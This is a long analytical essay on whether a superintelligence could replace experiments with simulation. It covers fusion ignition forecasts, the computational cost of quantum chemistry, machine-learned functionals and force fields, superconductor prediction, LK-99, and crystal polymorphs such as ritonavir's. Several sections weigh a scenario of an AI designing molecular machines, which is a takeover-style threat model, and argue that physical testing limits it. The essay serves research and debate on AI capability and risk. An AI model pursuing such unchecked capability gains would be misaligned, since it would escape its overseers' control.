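Gizmodo's *Scientists Taught AI to Predict Nuclear Fusion Success* gives that figure. But the abstract of a talk on the same work, Imperial College London's *Predicting fusion ignition*, gives a probability of around 50 per cent, forecast a week before the shot. It says this was much higher than for any previous design and was the first such forecast made before a shot. Slides by Kustowski, Gaffney and colleagues (2023), *Machine Learning Enabled Quantitative Prediction of the First-Ever Igniting Inertial Confinement Fusion*, describe the probability only as "high". The reason the numbers differ is unclear.

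The difference matters less than it might seem, because one success is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill. The December result favours a forecaster who said 74 per cent over one who said 50 per cent by about 1.5 to 1. Even against a forecaster who said 20 per cent, the ratio is below 4 to 1. It would take a long series of forecasts to show that about three-quarters of shots given a 74 per cent chance ignite.

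The comparison with 2010 is more informative. The same laboratory made both predictions, but the later one allowed for flaws that the earlier experiments had revealed. It also applied to a design close to the ones that had supplied the data, with about 8 per cent more laser energy and a somewhat thicker shell. The forecast is an achievement for simulation, but it depended on a decade of full-scale tests of earlier versions, so it is little help to anyone who hopes to avoid such tests.

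A superintelligence starting with the data of 2010 might have needed far fewer shots, because it could have considered more explanations for each failure and chosen experiments that quickly distinguished between them. Nobody knows how many shots it could have saved. It would still have had to measure how strongly the laser light scattered and what flaws the capsules had.

### Past ignition

Ignition brought the old problem back, because ignited fuel behaves differently from the fuel that supplied most of the data. Physicists cannot measure conditions in the hottest part of the fuel directly, so they infer them with simple models. *Learning interpretable ICF hot spot models with deep learning*, a conference poster from Livermore's field, warns that the rapid changes in ignited fuel may violate those models' assumptions and make them less accurate. It compares two neural networks with a simple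 model on a large collection of simulated shots, so a network that does well has learned to reproduce the simulation, including any errors in it.

Variation in how targets are made also still limits prediction. The record shot of April 2025 released 8.6 megajoules from 2.08 megajoules of laser energy, a gain of 4.13. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Record-Breaking Fusion Experiments* (2026) notes that it was a second try of a design that had released 5 megajoules the first time, and credits the improvement to a better-made target and better delivery of the laser energy. To predict the two results, a program would have needed data on each target as built.

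Simulation has worked well for finding causes. *Учёные увеличили выход термоядерной реакции на установке NIF в 2,2 раза* (2026), a Russian news report from November 2026, describes how Livermore researchers used simulation to trace some of the harmful mixing to abrupt changes in the composition of the capsule's shell. They made the changes gradual, and in two experiments the yield rose to as much as 2.2 times that of the most similar shot with the old shell. The NIF researchers could think of a cause, calculate a remedy and try it, whereas the designers of Castle Bravo had only one surprising yield and seem to have settled on the wrong explanation.

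Even so, the remedy may account for less of the improvement than the headline figure implies. One of the two experiments released 8.6 megajoules at a gain of 4.1, the same figures as the 2025 record, so the other was probably the first try, which released 5 megajoules. In that case, the old shell had yielded about 3.9 megajoules, and the new one yielded only 1.3 times as much on the first try and 2.2 times as much on the second. Much of the improvement would then be due to better workmanship.

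Weapons scientists now use ignition to check their other simulations. In the summer of 2025, a team led by Los Alamos cut windows into the wall of the cylinder to let out some of the X-rays from the burning fuel. This was risky because the slightest loss of energy can prevent ignition, but the shot still released 2.4 megajoules. Qubit's *A Földön valaha látott legfényesebb röntgensugarakat sikerült előállítani egy amerikai fúziós kísérletben* (2026) explains that the scientists want to aim the X-rays at samples of material to see how the materials behave in conditions known almost entirely from simulation. The results will help maintain the American stockpile.

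Such measurements are slow and expensive to collect. *National Ignition Facility Update* (Brunton, 2026), written by the facility's director, reports its first experiment to use fusion yield for modernising the stockpile. It also reports that growing damage to the laser's optics had forced a temporary limit on the laser's energy, so even a team that knew which experiments it wanted would have had to ration the most powerful ones.

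## What it costs to simulate molecules

The programs that model warheads and fusion capsules treat matter in bulk and rely heavily on measured properties of each material. A molecule or material that nobody has made has no measured properties, so a designer would have to calculate its behaviour from its electrons and atomic nuclei. Schrödinger's equation describes almost all of this behaviour, and for the smallest molecules its predictions match experiment to many decimal places once physicists add small corrections. Anything larger is difficult because of the amount of arithmetic required.

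Chemists also need accurate answers, because chemistry depends on small differences between large energies. They usually aim for an error below about 1 kilocalorie per mole (kcal/mol), which they call *chemical accuracy*. Molecules have to get over an energy barrier to react, and the reaction rate falls exponentially with the barrier's height. At room temperature, an error of 1 kcal/mol in the barrier changes the predicted rate by a factor of about five, and an error of 5 kcal/mol changes it by a factor of more than 4,000.

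### Counting arrangements of electrons

Electrons in a molecule occupy *orbitals*, roughly regions with a particular shape and energy. Each orbital can hold two electrons, one of each *spin* (a quantum property with two possible values). Because electrons repel each other, a chemist can't place them one at a time. The true state is a mixture of all the possible arrangements, and an exact calculation has to find one number for each arrangement.

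Take 20 electrons, 10 of each spin, in 20 orbitals. The 10 electrons of one spin can fill the orbitals in 184,756 ways, and so can the other 10. The number of arrangements is therefore

184,756² ≈ 3.4 × 10¹⁰.

At eight bytes per number, the list takes up about 270 gigabytes, which a large computer can hold. With 40 electrons in 40 orbitals, there are about 1.9 × 10²² arrangements, and the list would take up 150 billion terabytes. Four water molecules have 40 electrons in total, and an accurate treatment would need far more than 40 orbitals.

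Adding one orbital and one electron multiplies the number of possible arrangements of electrons by almost four, so a computer with a million times more memory could handle only about ten more orbitals. A superintelligence could not change this count, so it would have to avoid listing every arrangement, as chemists already do.

### Approximations that chemists can afford

The most widely used approximation is *density functional theory* (DFT). In 1964 Pierre Hohenberg and Walter Kohn proved that the lowest energy of a group of electrons depends only on their density, which is the average number of electrons per unit of volume at each point in space. Describing the density takes much less data than listing the electrons' possible arrangements. A DFT program starts with a guess at the density and calculates the average field it produces. It then calculates how single electrons would settle in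 that field, adds up their densities to get a new total, and repeats the process until the density stops changing.

The computing time for a density functional theory (DFT) calculation grows roughly as the cube of the system's size, so a molecule twice as large takes about 8 times as long. One part of the energy, the *exchange-correlation functional*, has to account for everything the average field leaves out, and nobody knows its exact form. Luise, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Accurate and scalable exchange-correlation with deep learning*, note that users have to choose among hundreds of approximate versions, often by checking which one agrees with experiments. A DFT calculation can therefore depend on past measurements even if the user enters no experimental data.

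*Coupled cluster* is more accurate than DFT. It starts from one arrangement of the electrons and adds corrections for electrons that move to other orbitals one, two or three at a time, though the corrections for three are approximate. With all of these included, it usually achieves chemical accuracy, but the computing time grows as the seventh power of the molecule's size, so doubling the size makes the calculation take 128 times as long. If a molecule takes an hour with either method, one ten times larger takes six weeks with DFT and more than 1,100 years with coupled cluster.

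The common forms of DFT are often wrong by several kcal/mol, especially for reaction barriers, and they mistakenly include some repulsion between each electron and itself. Coupled cluster starts from a single arrangement of the electrons, so it goes wrong when several arrangements matter about equally, as they do when a bond is half broken and in many compounds of metals such as iron.

### Making the atoms move

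These methods give the energy of atoms in fixed positions, but a designer often needs to know how the atoms will move. In *molecular dynamics*, a program calculates the force on every atom, moves each one a tiny distance according to Newton's laws, and repeats. Each step can cover only about a femtosecond (10⁻¹⁵ seconds), because a hydrogen atom in a bond vibrates about once every ten femtoseconds and longer steps would miss the vibration.

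One second of motion therefore needs about 10¹⁵ steps. A computer running a thousand steps a second would take more than 30,000 years. Extra processors can each handle some of the atoms within a step, but they can't start the next step until the current one is finished.

Chemists can avoid some of the waiting by running many short simulations in parallel and combining the results, pushing a molecule over a barrier that it would rarely cross by itself, or treating a group of atoms as one particle. To do this well, they need some idea of which motions matter. They also save time by replacing quantum calculations with simple formulas that treat bonds as springs, whose stiffness they fit to experiments or to density functional theory calculations. Most of these formulas cannot describe a bond breaking.

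### The band-gap argument

titotal, the physicist who criticised the story of the falling apple, wrote a second post in 2023 about band gaps, brains and bioweapons. It argues that even an AI that knew all the relevant laws of physics would lack the computing power to apply them accurately enough. The main example comes from titotal's own field.

Electrons in a crystal can have energies only within certain ranges. The *band gap* of a semiconductor is the width of the forbidden range just above the energies that its electrons normally fill. It determines the colour of an LED and which light a solar cell can absorb. According to titotal, current methods cannot guarantee a calculation of an unfamiliar material's band gap to within 1 per cent, however long the calculation runs.

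The simplest common version of DFT often gives a gap half the real width or less. A method called GW takes more computation and does much better, but in a comparison published in 2006 even its full version was off by about 7 per cent for calcium oxide, 8 per cent for diamond and 11 per cent for zinc oxide. Errors of that size can matter, because a crystal with a gap of 2.5 electronvolts gives off blue-green light, but the light would be green if the gap were 8 per cent narrower and blue if it were 8 per cent wider.

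GW also scales worse, as the fourth power of the number of electrons. titotal illustrates this with a 128-core computer that needs one minute for a simple DFT calculation on 100 electrons:

| Electrons | Simple DFT | GW |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 minute | 100 minutes |
| 1,000 | 16 hours | 2 years |
| 10,000 | 2 years | 19,000 years |

titotal thinks a superintelligence would face the same problem. With a given amount of computing there is some best accuracy that any method can achieve. Nobody knows what it is, and no law of nature guarantees that it is good enough. Other properties can be harder to calculate than the band gap, such as how easily electrons move through the crystal. A real block of silicon also contains impurities, and nobody can calculate their effect without first finding out which ones are there.

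titotal does think simulation is useful for screening. A physicist can run rough calculations on thousands of candidate materials and make only the few that look best. But Luise and colleagues say that such screening often passes too many candidates to the laboratory, where a large fraction fail.

titotal then applies the argument to a scenario of Yudkowsky's in which an AI designs proteins that assemble into the first molecular machines. The AI would have to predict how these machines respond to electrical signals, for example, which means using one uncertain model as the input to another. titotal puts the chance that at least one step of the plan is beyond practical calculation at over 99 per cent, though the post describes its judgments about the individual steps as guesses.

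Several commenters replied that a problem can be hard for one method and easy for another. One said that even when a cipher can't be broken mathematically, an attacker can sometimes recover the key by timing how long the computer takes to use it. Another doubted that physicists would still be using GW in a century, and thought a clever theorist could already find a better method for diamond. titotal answered that some tasks really are impossible, and that anyone who claims a workable plan exists has to show it.

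titotal's standard, a method that works for *any* material, is also stricter than most designers need, because they can choose a material that is easy to calculate or that somebody has already measured. That helps much less if the design depends on a property that only an unusual material has.

The commenters are right that the failure of current methods doesn't prove that every method will fail. But this doesn't show that a better method exists, and more recent work in chemistry is better evidence of whether one does.

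### A functional learned from better calculations

In 2023 titotal expected machine learning mainly to make calculations faster, but allowed that a better exchange-correlation functional might make them more accurate. Luise and colleagues, most of whom work at Microsoft, have since built one. Their functional, Skala, is a small neural network with about 385,000 adjustable numbers. They trained it on about 400,000 energy differences, nearly all from calculations of at least coupled-cluster quality. Those calculations are practical for small molecules, and Skala achieves some of their accuracy on larger molecules in about the same computing time as ordinary DFT.

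The table compares Skala with three established functionals. r²SCAN takes about as much computation as Skala, while B3LYP and ωB97M-V are hybrids, a class of functionals that takes more. The errors are in kcal/mol, and the overall figure is a weighted average over 55 sets of tests that mostly leave out metals such as iron.

| Functional | Overall | Reaction barriers | Self-repulsion tests | Forms of the C₆₀ molecule |
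|---|---|---|---|---|
| r²SCAN | 7.3 | 7.0 | 18.2 | 5.3 |
| B3LYP | 6.4 | 5.1 | 18.1 | 2.4 |
| ωB97M-V | 3.2 | 1.3 | 10.8 | 11.9 |
| Skala | 2.8 | 1.8 | 12.7 | 8.2 |

Skala's overall error is well under half that of r²SCAN, and on a graphics processor the part of the calculation that differs between them takes at most 30 per cent longer with Skala. For decades chemists needed more computing time to get more accurate results, and Skala largely removes that tradeoff for this part of chemistry. This supports the commenters, because the improvement came from a better idea and a faster computer alone could not have produced it.

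But the improvement is uneven. On 183 small molecules that coupled cluster handles well, Skala's average error in the energy needed to separate a molecule into atoms was 0.92 kcal/mol, within chemical accuracy. Adding 17 molecules in which several arrangements of electrons matter raised the average to 1.23, so the average error on those 17 must have been about 4.6. Skala had no training data for such molecules. Luise and colleagues say that producing large amounts of accurate data for them will require new scientific advances.

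Skala also needed training data suited to each task. When the team trained it only on molecules at rest and on reaction paths, it predicted the shapes of molecules no better than much simpler functionals. After they added about 20,000 slightly distorted molecules, it matched or beat the best hybrids. A superintelligence could choose its training data more cleverly, but it would still need a method that gives the right answers to train on.

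The scores above don't settle the band-gap problem, because they are all for molecules. Skala also still does badly on tests of self-repulsion, one of the main reasons DFT gets band gaps wrong. *Native implementation of the machine-learned Skala exchange-correlation functional in CP2K* (2026) extends Skala's use to liquids and solids, so physicists can now test it on crystals.

### Force fields learned from DFT

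Other researchers use machine learning to replace DFT altogether. A learned *force field* is a neural network that takes the positions of atoms and returns their energy and the forces on them, much faster than DFT can. It needs a great many examples. Levine, Shuaibi and colleagues (2025), in *The Open Molecules 2025 (OMol25) Dataset, Evaluations, and Models*, describe a collection from Meta of more than 140 million DFT calculations, covering 83 elements and systems of up to 350 atoms. The calculations took 6.6 billion core-hours, or about 750,000 years on a single processor core. (Meta ran nearly all of them on servers that would otherwise have been idle.)

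Other projects have built on OMol25. *UMA* (2025) introduces a family of models that Meta first trained on 75 million of the molecular calculations. *Zatom-2* (2026) combines OMol25 with OMat24, a set of about 118 million DFT calculations on materials.

Levine and colleagues tested a recent model, UMA-S-1.2, on several kinds of chemistry that they had kept out of its training. Its errors in predicting forces were nearly four times as large for metal compounds taken from measured crystal structures as for new chemical formulas of familiar kinds, and almost seven times as large for unfamiliar reactions. Part of the increase may be because forces are larger when bonds break. Still, a new device is likely to depend on unfamiliar chemistry, where the model was least accurate.

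These errors measure only how far the model departs from DFT, which has errors of its own. Meta used ωB97M-V, one of the best functionals available, but the barriers it predicts are still off by more than 1 kcal/mol on average. The dataset also relies on experiments, because many of its protein and DNA fragments come from structures that biologists measured.

Learned force fields need less computation than DFT for each step of molecular dynamics, which allows much longer simulations that can include chemical reactions. They do not reduce the number of steps, so simulating a process that takes a full second is still far from feasible unless somebody finds a way to skip most of the motion.

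Protein folding is the best-known case in which prediction has replaced step-by-step simulation. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. Many proteins take milliseconds or longer to fold, which would take 10¹² or more steps to simulate. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicts the final shape without following the motion. It learned from measured structures and from comparisons of related proteins across many species. The public archive of measured structures, the Protein Data Bank, opened in 1971 and holds more than 200,000, according to *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (2025). Yudkowsky cites AlphaFold against critics who had doubted that even a superintelligence could predict how proteins fold, and he was right on that point. But AlphaFold relied on decades of measurements instead of simulation, and no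 such archive exists for a kind of molecular machine that nobody has built.

### Quantum computers and a cluster of iron

A quantum computer stores information in *qubits*, which can be in a mixture of states just as electrons can, so it could represent the true state of a molecule without listing every arrangement. titotal thought quantum computers might eventually help. *Quantum chemistry, classical heuristics, and quantum advantage* (2024) distinguishes exponential, polynomial and constant-factor advantages over ordinary computers. The last two could be very useful, but only an exponential advantage would make a hopeless calculation manageable however large the molecule.

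Lee, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Is there evidence for exponential quantum advantage in quantum chemistry?*, looked for an exponential advantage in finding the lowest energy of typical molecules, and did not find good evidence of one. (The team included researchers from Google's and Amazon's quantum-computing groups, who had no obvious reason to play the technology down.)

In the standard method for calculating a molecule's energy on a quantum computer, someone first prepares an approximation of the molecule's state. The chance that a run gives the right energy equals the share of the true state in that approximation. Lee and colleagues studied clusters of iron and sulphur and found that, for the simplest kind of starting state, this share fell exponentially as they added metal atoms. It was about one in ten million for the FeMo-cofactor, a cluster of seven iron atoms and one molybdenum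 atom that bacteria use to turn nitrogen from the air into ammonia. A quantum computer starting from that kind of state would need about ten million runs, on average, to get the right energy once.

A better starting state would fix this, but researchers usually have to find it on an ordinary computer. If the computer can find a very good starting state, it may also be able to find the energy, in which case the exponential advantage disappears.

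Lee and colleagues also found that ordinary computers do better than the usual scaling suggests. An electron at one end of a long molecule hardly affects an electron at the other end, so a version of coupled cluster can treat most such distant pairs crudely. They tested it on chains of up to 120 carbon atoms. The computation needed grew almost in proportion to length, so doubling a long chain takes about twice as much, compared with 128 times as much for standard coupled cluster. For chains of up to 20 carbon atoms, where they had measurements to compare with, the error per carbon atom stayed about the same. How well this works depends on the molecule, though, and Lee and colleagues say that strongly correlated materials, in which electrons affect one another too much for the usual approximations, remain challenging.

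Work on the FeMo-cofactor has since shown how insight can make a simulation more accurate. Researchers often use a simplified model of it, with 113 electrons in 76 orbitals, to estimate how useful a quantum computer would be. The electrons can be arranged in the orbitals in more than 10³⁵ ways, and an earlier attempt to calculate the model's energy on ordinary computers was off by about 63 kcal/mol. *Classical computational simulation of the FeMo-cofactor model to chemical accuracy* (Zhai, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports an estimate with an uncertainty of about 1 kcal/mol, also from ordinary computers.

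The researchers realised that the lowest-energy state was one of many fairly simple candidates with nearly the same energy, rather than an intricate mixture, so the task was mainly to rank them. They started from 78,750 guesses, discarded most of them with quick calculations, and used more demanding methods on the few that remained. The largest set of calculations took about 2.8 million core-hours. Frontier, one of the world's fastest supercomputers, would take less than a minute to run that set at perfect efficiency. A recent estimate for a quantum computer was 8.6 hours.

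This is strong evidence for the commenters' reply to titotal, since the hardware was ordinary and the improvement came from understanding the problem. The same insight would help a quantum computer, because using one of the simple candidates as the starting state would probably cut the number of runs from ten million to a handful.

But the estimate depends on extrapolation. The largest calculation of one type left the energy almost 9 kcal/mol too high, and Zhai and colleagues corrected for this by fitting a curve to the trend, a method they had checked on a smaller cluster. They acknowledge that no formal theory justifies the extrapolation. Without it, a calculation would need about 4 billion core-hours to come within 1 kcal/mol of the same answer. Two of the candidates also had energies so close that the team could not tell which was lower.

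The calculation also covers a model of the cluster at rest, with atomic positions from X-ray experiments. It doesn't show how the cluster makes ammonia, which a chemist would need to know to copy it. When the team tried more realistic models, they had to go back to a less computationally demanding method that could misjudge the energy differences between candidates by about 5 kcal/mol.

### What the proofs of hardness rule out

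Theorists have shown that for some systems of interacting particles, finding the lowest energy would probably take even a quantum computer exponential time. In 2009 Norbert Schuch and Frank Verstraete showed that a fast and exact functional for density functional theory (DFT) could be used to solve any of these problems quickly. If the problems are as hard as nearly all experts believe, not even a superintelligence will find such a functional.

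These proofs are about the worst case, which a theorist can construct by arranging the forces so that finding the lowest energy amounts to solving a difficult puzzle. Lee and colleagues point out that such systems may have little to do with ordinary chemistry. A proof that no method works quickly for every molecule does not show that any particular molecule is hard. It also doesn't rule out fast methods with small errors, and chemists seldom need an error much below 1 kcal/mol.

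There is also a physical reason to doubt that the worst case is common. If a molecule's lowest-energy state were extremely hard to find, the molecule would have trouble reaching it too. It would get stuck in some other state, as the atoms in glass do when it cools, and a designer would want to predict that state instead. But predicting where a material gets stuck requires simulating how it got there, which can take just as much computation.

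The lack of a proof also doesn't make a calculation practical. Lee and colleagues suspect that the computation needed for many unsolved problems in chemistry grows only polynomially, but say it may still be impractically large. They also considered only a molecule's lowest energy, not how molecules move and react over time. A designer of a new material or molecular machine would usually need to know both.

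## Material properties that theory failed to predict

A physicist with unlimited computing power would still need to know what to look for. In *More Is Different*, Anderson (1972) accepted that a few fundamental laws govern all ordinary matter, but denied that anyone could reconstruct the world from them. He argued that many interacting particles together have *emergent properties*, which are hard to foresee from the laws governing each particle.

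"More Is Different" compares ammonia with sugar. Ammonia is a pyramid-shaped molecule with a nitrogen atom at the top and three hydrogen atoms at the base. The nitrogen tunnels back and forth through the base tens of billions of times a second, so on average it is on neither side. A sugar molecule could in principle turn into its mirror image in the same way, but it is so large that this practically never happens. A theorist who solved Schrödinger's equation for the lowest-energy state of one sugar molecule would find an equal mixture of the two mirror images, whereas ordinary sugar contains only one of them.

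Anderson gave reasons to expect prediction to be difficult, but a superintelligence might foresee things that human theorists miss. The record of theorists' successes and failures at prediction is therefore better evidence than his general argument.

### Copper oxides

A *superconductor* carries electric current without resistance below its *critical temperature*. Physicists discovered the effect in mercury in 1911, but nobody explained it until 1957, 31 years after Schrödinger published his equation. By the early 1980s the highest known critical temperature was 23 kelvin (K), or 23 degrees above absolute zero, and many theorists doubted that it could go much above 30 K.

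In 1986 Georg Bednorz and Alex Müller, at IBM's laboratory near Zurich, found signs of superconductivity at about 30 K in an oxide of lanthanum, barium and copper. Within a year other researchers had reached 93 K with a related compound, and the record for copper oxides at ordinary pressure is now about 135 K. No theory had predicted any of this. Bednorz and Müller suspected that electrons in some oxides would interact unusually strongly with the vibrations of the crystal, but most physicists now think that something else causes the superconductivity. Density functional theory (DFT) calculations of the time wrongly predicted that the parent compound, an insulator, would be a metal.

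Forty years later physicists still don't agree on the cause. Bathinda (2026), in *40 years of cuprate high-Tc superconductors*, describes three schools of thought about why the electrons form pairs, as they must in order to superconduct:

- Magnetic fluctuations pull the electrons together. One objection is that the fluctuations come from the same electrons that they are supposed to pair, so they should weaken as more electrons pair up.
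- The electrons only repel each other, but can still pair in an arrangement that keeps them apart. Theorists have a clear picture of how this works when the repulsion is weak, which it is not in copper oxides.
- A magnetic interaction called *superexchange* favours opposite spins on neighbouring atoms, and this holds the pairs together. Anderson himself took this view.

A 2022 experiment gave some support to superexchange. Researchers scanned a crystal in which the energy needed to move an electron between copper and oxygen varies from place to place. They found fewer electron pairs where that energy was higher, and the rate of decrease roughly matched an earlier calculation. Bathinda leaves open whether other physicists will accept this as the answer.

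Hiroi (2026), in *Introduction to High-Temperature Superconductivity for Solid State Chemists*, calls the understanding of copper oxides "still fragmented", though he expects the explanation to turn out fairly simple. *Can LLMs extract scientific consensus?* (2026) describes using language models to sort 5,446 papers on copper oxides and other unusual superconductors by the mechanism they support. On average, each paper at least partly supported 1.8 mechanisms. According to *Accelerating the Search for Superconductors Using Machine Learning* (2025), proposed mechanisms for these materials do not give numerical predictions of the critical temperature.

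High-temperature superconductivity in copper oxides is the best example of a property that theorists failed to predict even though they knew the equation governing electrons and nuclei. Bednorz and Müller discovered it with only ordinary laboratory equipment, and engineers now wind magnets from copper-oxide tape without knowing why it superconducts. A superintelligence that could not predict such a material could still discover one through many small experiments.

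### Hydrogen sulphide

Theorists did much better with hydrogen sulphide. In 2014 a group in China calculated that it would superconduct at up to about 80 K under a pressure of more than a million atmospheres. Later that year Defang Duan and colleagues calculated a critical temperature of 191 to 204 K for a related compound with three hydrogen atoms per sulphur atom. Mikhail Eremets and his team in Germany set out to test the first prediction, and in 2015 they reported superconductivity at 203 K. The hydrogen sulphide had broken down under pressure and formed the compound Duan's group had studied.

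Theorists could calculate this because hydrogen sulphide is a *conventional* superconductor, in which vibrations of the crystal pair the electrons. A passing electron pulls the positively charged atomic nuclei slightly towards it. They are heavy and slow to move back, so for a moment they leave a region of extra positive charge that attracts a second electron. A standard formula for the critical temperature is

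*T* = (*θ*/1.45) × exp[−1.04(1 + *λ*) / (*λ* − *μ*(1 + 0.62*λ*))],

where *θ* measures how fast the atoms vibrate, expressed as a temperature, *λ* is the strength of the attraction, and *μ* represents the repulsion that remains between the electrons. Hydrogen is the lightest element, so it vibrates fast and *θ* is large. Neil Ashcroft suggested in 1968 that metallic hydrogen would be an excellent superconductor for this reason.

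DFT describes the electrons in such a material well, because each moves almost independently through the average field of the others. It also gives the vibrations of the atomic nuclei, so a theorist can calculate *θ* and *λ*. These vibrations hardly change when the electrons pair up, so the theorist can calculate them first and the pairing afterwards.

Neither shortcut works for copper oxides. Their electrons repel each other so strongly that one electron's motion depends on where the others are, so an average field describes them poorly. Bathinda quotes Anderson's figures of 2 electronvolts for the repulsion and 0.12 for superexchange, whereas crystal vibrations in most metals have energies of a few hundredths of an electronvolt. If the electrons themselves cause the pairing, a theorist has to solve for everything at once. Chemists struggle to simulate iron clusters for the same reason,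 and a solid has vastly more electrons.

### AI-guided searches for superconductors

Being able to calculate a critical temperature is not enough to find new superconductors, because there are far too many possible compounds to check. SciTechDaily's *The Search for Room Temperature Superconductors Just Got a Huge AI Boost* quotes the physicist Päivi Törmä, who says researchers have found over 7,000 superconductors, mostly by luck, and predicted only about 20 by theory. Machine learning speeds up the search by picking out promising candidates for more careful calculation.

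Törmä belongs to a team that predicted and then made two such compounds. *Machine Learning-Guided Discovery of Kagome Superconductors YRu3B2 and LuRu3B2* (Albu Mustaf, K. P. and colleagues, 2025) confirmed that both superconduct, but at lower temperatures than predicted. The team had at first passed over LuRu₃B₂ because calculations suggested that its crystal might be unstable at low temperatures.

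Prakash, Gibson and colleagues (2025) describe a more ambitious search in *Guided Diffusion for the Discovery of New Superconductors*. They had an AI model generate 200,000 crystal structures, narrowed these down to 773 with a calculated critical temperature above 5 K, and tried to make 18. Nine of the samples superconducted above 4.2 K, the lowest temperature they tested, but X-rays showed that the predicted crystals had generally not formed. Most of the superconducting samples contained disordered alloys or known compounds, many of them from families already known to superconduct. Only two of the 18 designs were calculated to be stable, and neither superconducted above 4.2 K.

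The table compares some of these predictions with measurements. The ranges for the last three compounds come from two assumed values of *μ*, which is hard to calculate.

| Material | Predicted, K | Measured, K | Did the predicted crystal form? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrogen sulphide (H₃S) | 191 to 204 | 203 | Yes |
| YRu₃B₂ | 3.37 | 0.81 | Yes |
| LuRu₃B₂ | 1.88 | 0.95 | Yes |
| Nb₂TaZr | 13.7 to 19.6 | 9.7 | No, a disordered alloy |
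| Re₄TaZr | 12.9 to 18.7 | 5.25 | No, a known compound and an alloy |
| MoTaTi₂ | 9.5 to 16.5 | None above 4.2 | Not checked |

The formula helps to explain why weak superconductors are hard to predict. For YRu₃B₂, Albu Mustaf and colleagues calculated a *λ* of 0.477, while their measurements imply about 0.44. With their measured *θ* of 284 K and the usual *μ* of 0.13, the formula gives 1.35 K for the calculated *λ* and 0.84 K for the measured one. An 8 per cent error in the attraction raises the predicted critical temperature by about 60 per cent. The attraction in hydrogen sulphide is much stronger, so the same error would change the prediction by a much smaller percentage.

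Li, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Fusion of Large Atomic and Language Models to Accelerate Superconductor Discovery*, screened 2.4 million crystals in 28 hours on a graphics processor. Their system combined a model of atoms with language models that read the literature, and it picked out 68,000 candidates. The team made four new superconductors, with critical temperatures from 2.5 to 6.5 K. Four compounds are too few to estimate how many of the 68,000 would superconduct. All four are alloys of rhenium with zirconium or hafnium, a family already known to include superconductors. Such searches have so far been good at finding more materials of a familiar kind, and none of these materials has a critical temperature close to those of the copper oxides.

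### LK-99

In July 2023 a South Korean team claimed that LK-99, a lead-based mineral with some of its lead replaced by copper, superconducted at ordinary pressure up to about 400 K, well above the boiling point of water. Within days Sinéad Griffin of Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory posted a density functional theory (DFT) calculation that many social media users took as confirmation.

The calculation had shown only that if copper atoms replaced lead at one particular site in a perfectly ordered crystal, the material would have *flat bands*, meaning that many electron states would have almost the same energy. Several families of high-temperature superconductors have flat bands, so this was a clue. But Griffin had not calculated a critical temperature or shown that the electrons would pair. She also noted that copper would be more stable at a different site.

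Electrons in a flat band lower their energy only slightly by moving, so their repulsion matters more. This can lead to superconductivity, but it can also lead to magnetism or hold the electrons in place, making the material an insulator. DFT predicted that LK-99 would be a metal, the same mistake it had made with the parent compound of the copper oxides. Later calculations that treated the repulsion more carefully predicted an insulator.

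Laboratories established in about a month that LK-99 was not a room-temperature superconductor. Researchers in Stuttgart grew pure crystals of it, which were transparent and did not conduct electricity. Other groups traced the sudden drop in resistance to copper sulphide, an impurity whose structure changes at about the temperature where the drop occurred. They also explained the videos of half-floating fragments by ordinary magnetism.

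A superintelligence would presumably know that a flat band doesn't prove superconductivity. It would still have had trouble explaining the original measurements by calculation alone, because an impurity caused them and the calculations assumed a perfect crystal.

### Which crystal will form

The experiments of Prakash and colleagues point to a more basic problem, that a calculated property is useless if the atoms do not form the structure assumed in the calculation. Public databases now list hundreds of thousands of compounds that DFT predicts to be stable, meaning that they should not break down into other compounds. *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions* (Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues, 2026) describes attempts to make 34 compounds that the databases listed as stable or nearly so. Six formed a predicted structure, and three of those were new compounds.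 Ten formed disordered versions, in which elements predicted to occupy separate sites shared them at random, and eleven separated into a mixture of other substances.

Heat is one reason for the disorder. At 1,000 °C, letting two elements share a set of sites equally and at random lowers the free energy (the quantity that decides which form is stable at a given temperature) by

*kT* ln 2 ≈ 0.076 electronvolts per site,

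where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the temperature in kelvin. An ordered crystal wins only if order saves more energy than this. The usual DFT calculation considers ordered crystals at absolute zero, so it misses the effect. Once researchers know about this they can correct for it, and Di Gianluca and colleagues recommend filtering out compounds that are likely to be disordered.

Success also depends heavily on how familiar the chemistry is. Di Gianluca and colleagues compare two earlier tests. In one, the 16 predicted compounds all came from a single family whose stable members chemists understood well, and 15 formed. In the other, the 15 candidates were less familiar sulphides and selenides, and none formed. Successes can also be difficult to count. In 2023, researchers at a robotic laboratory in Berkeley reported making 41 new compounds out of 58 targets, but critics who re-examined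 the X-ray data concluded that none were new. The researchers later revised their count to 36 of 57, and explained that they counted partly disordered versions and that by "new" they had meant new to their prediction system.

No theory had predicted that plutonium takes six solid forms between room temperature and its melting point, more than any other element at ordinary pressure. One of them takes up about a quarter more space than the room-temperature form and shrinks when heated. Metallurgists at Los Alamos discovered the forms by measuring small samples, after finding unexplained differences in density between samples.

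Plutonium is difficult to model because some of its electrons are on the borderline between bonding with neighbouring atoms and staying with their own. Simple DFT predicts far too high a density for the metal's least dense form. If theorists let the electrons become magnetic, they get the right density, but also a magnetism that experimenters have not found. In 2003 theorists used a method designed for strongly interacting electrons to predict how the atoms in that form vibrate, and measurements later that year broadly agreed. Metallurgists had needed this kind of theory almost sixty years earlier.

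### Ritonavir and the blind tests

Abbott Laboratories began selling ritonavir, an HIV drug, in 1996. Two years later some of its capsules failed a routine test of how quickly they dissolved. The drug had begun to crystallise in a previously unknown form that dissolved far less easily, so patients would have absorbed too little. The new crystals acted as seeds for more of their kind, and Abbott soon could not reliably make the old form in any plant they had reached. As with Fogbank, a manufacturer had lost the ability to make a material it had made successfully for years. Abbott withdrew the capsules in 1998 and gave patients a liquid version until it had developed a replacement.

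Nobody had predicted ritonavir's second crystal form, and the methods of the 1990s could hardly have done so. Ritonavir is a long, flexible molecule that can bend into many shapes, each of which can pack into a crystal in many ways. The possible crystals also have very similar energies. Jonas Nyman and Graeme Day calculated in 2015 that more than half of the known pairs of crystal forms of the same molecule differ in energy by less than about 0.5 kcal/mol, which is half the error chemists usually aim for.

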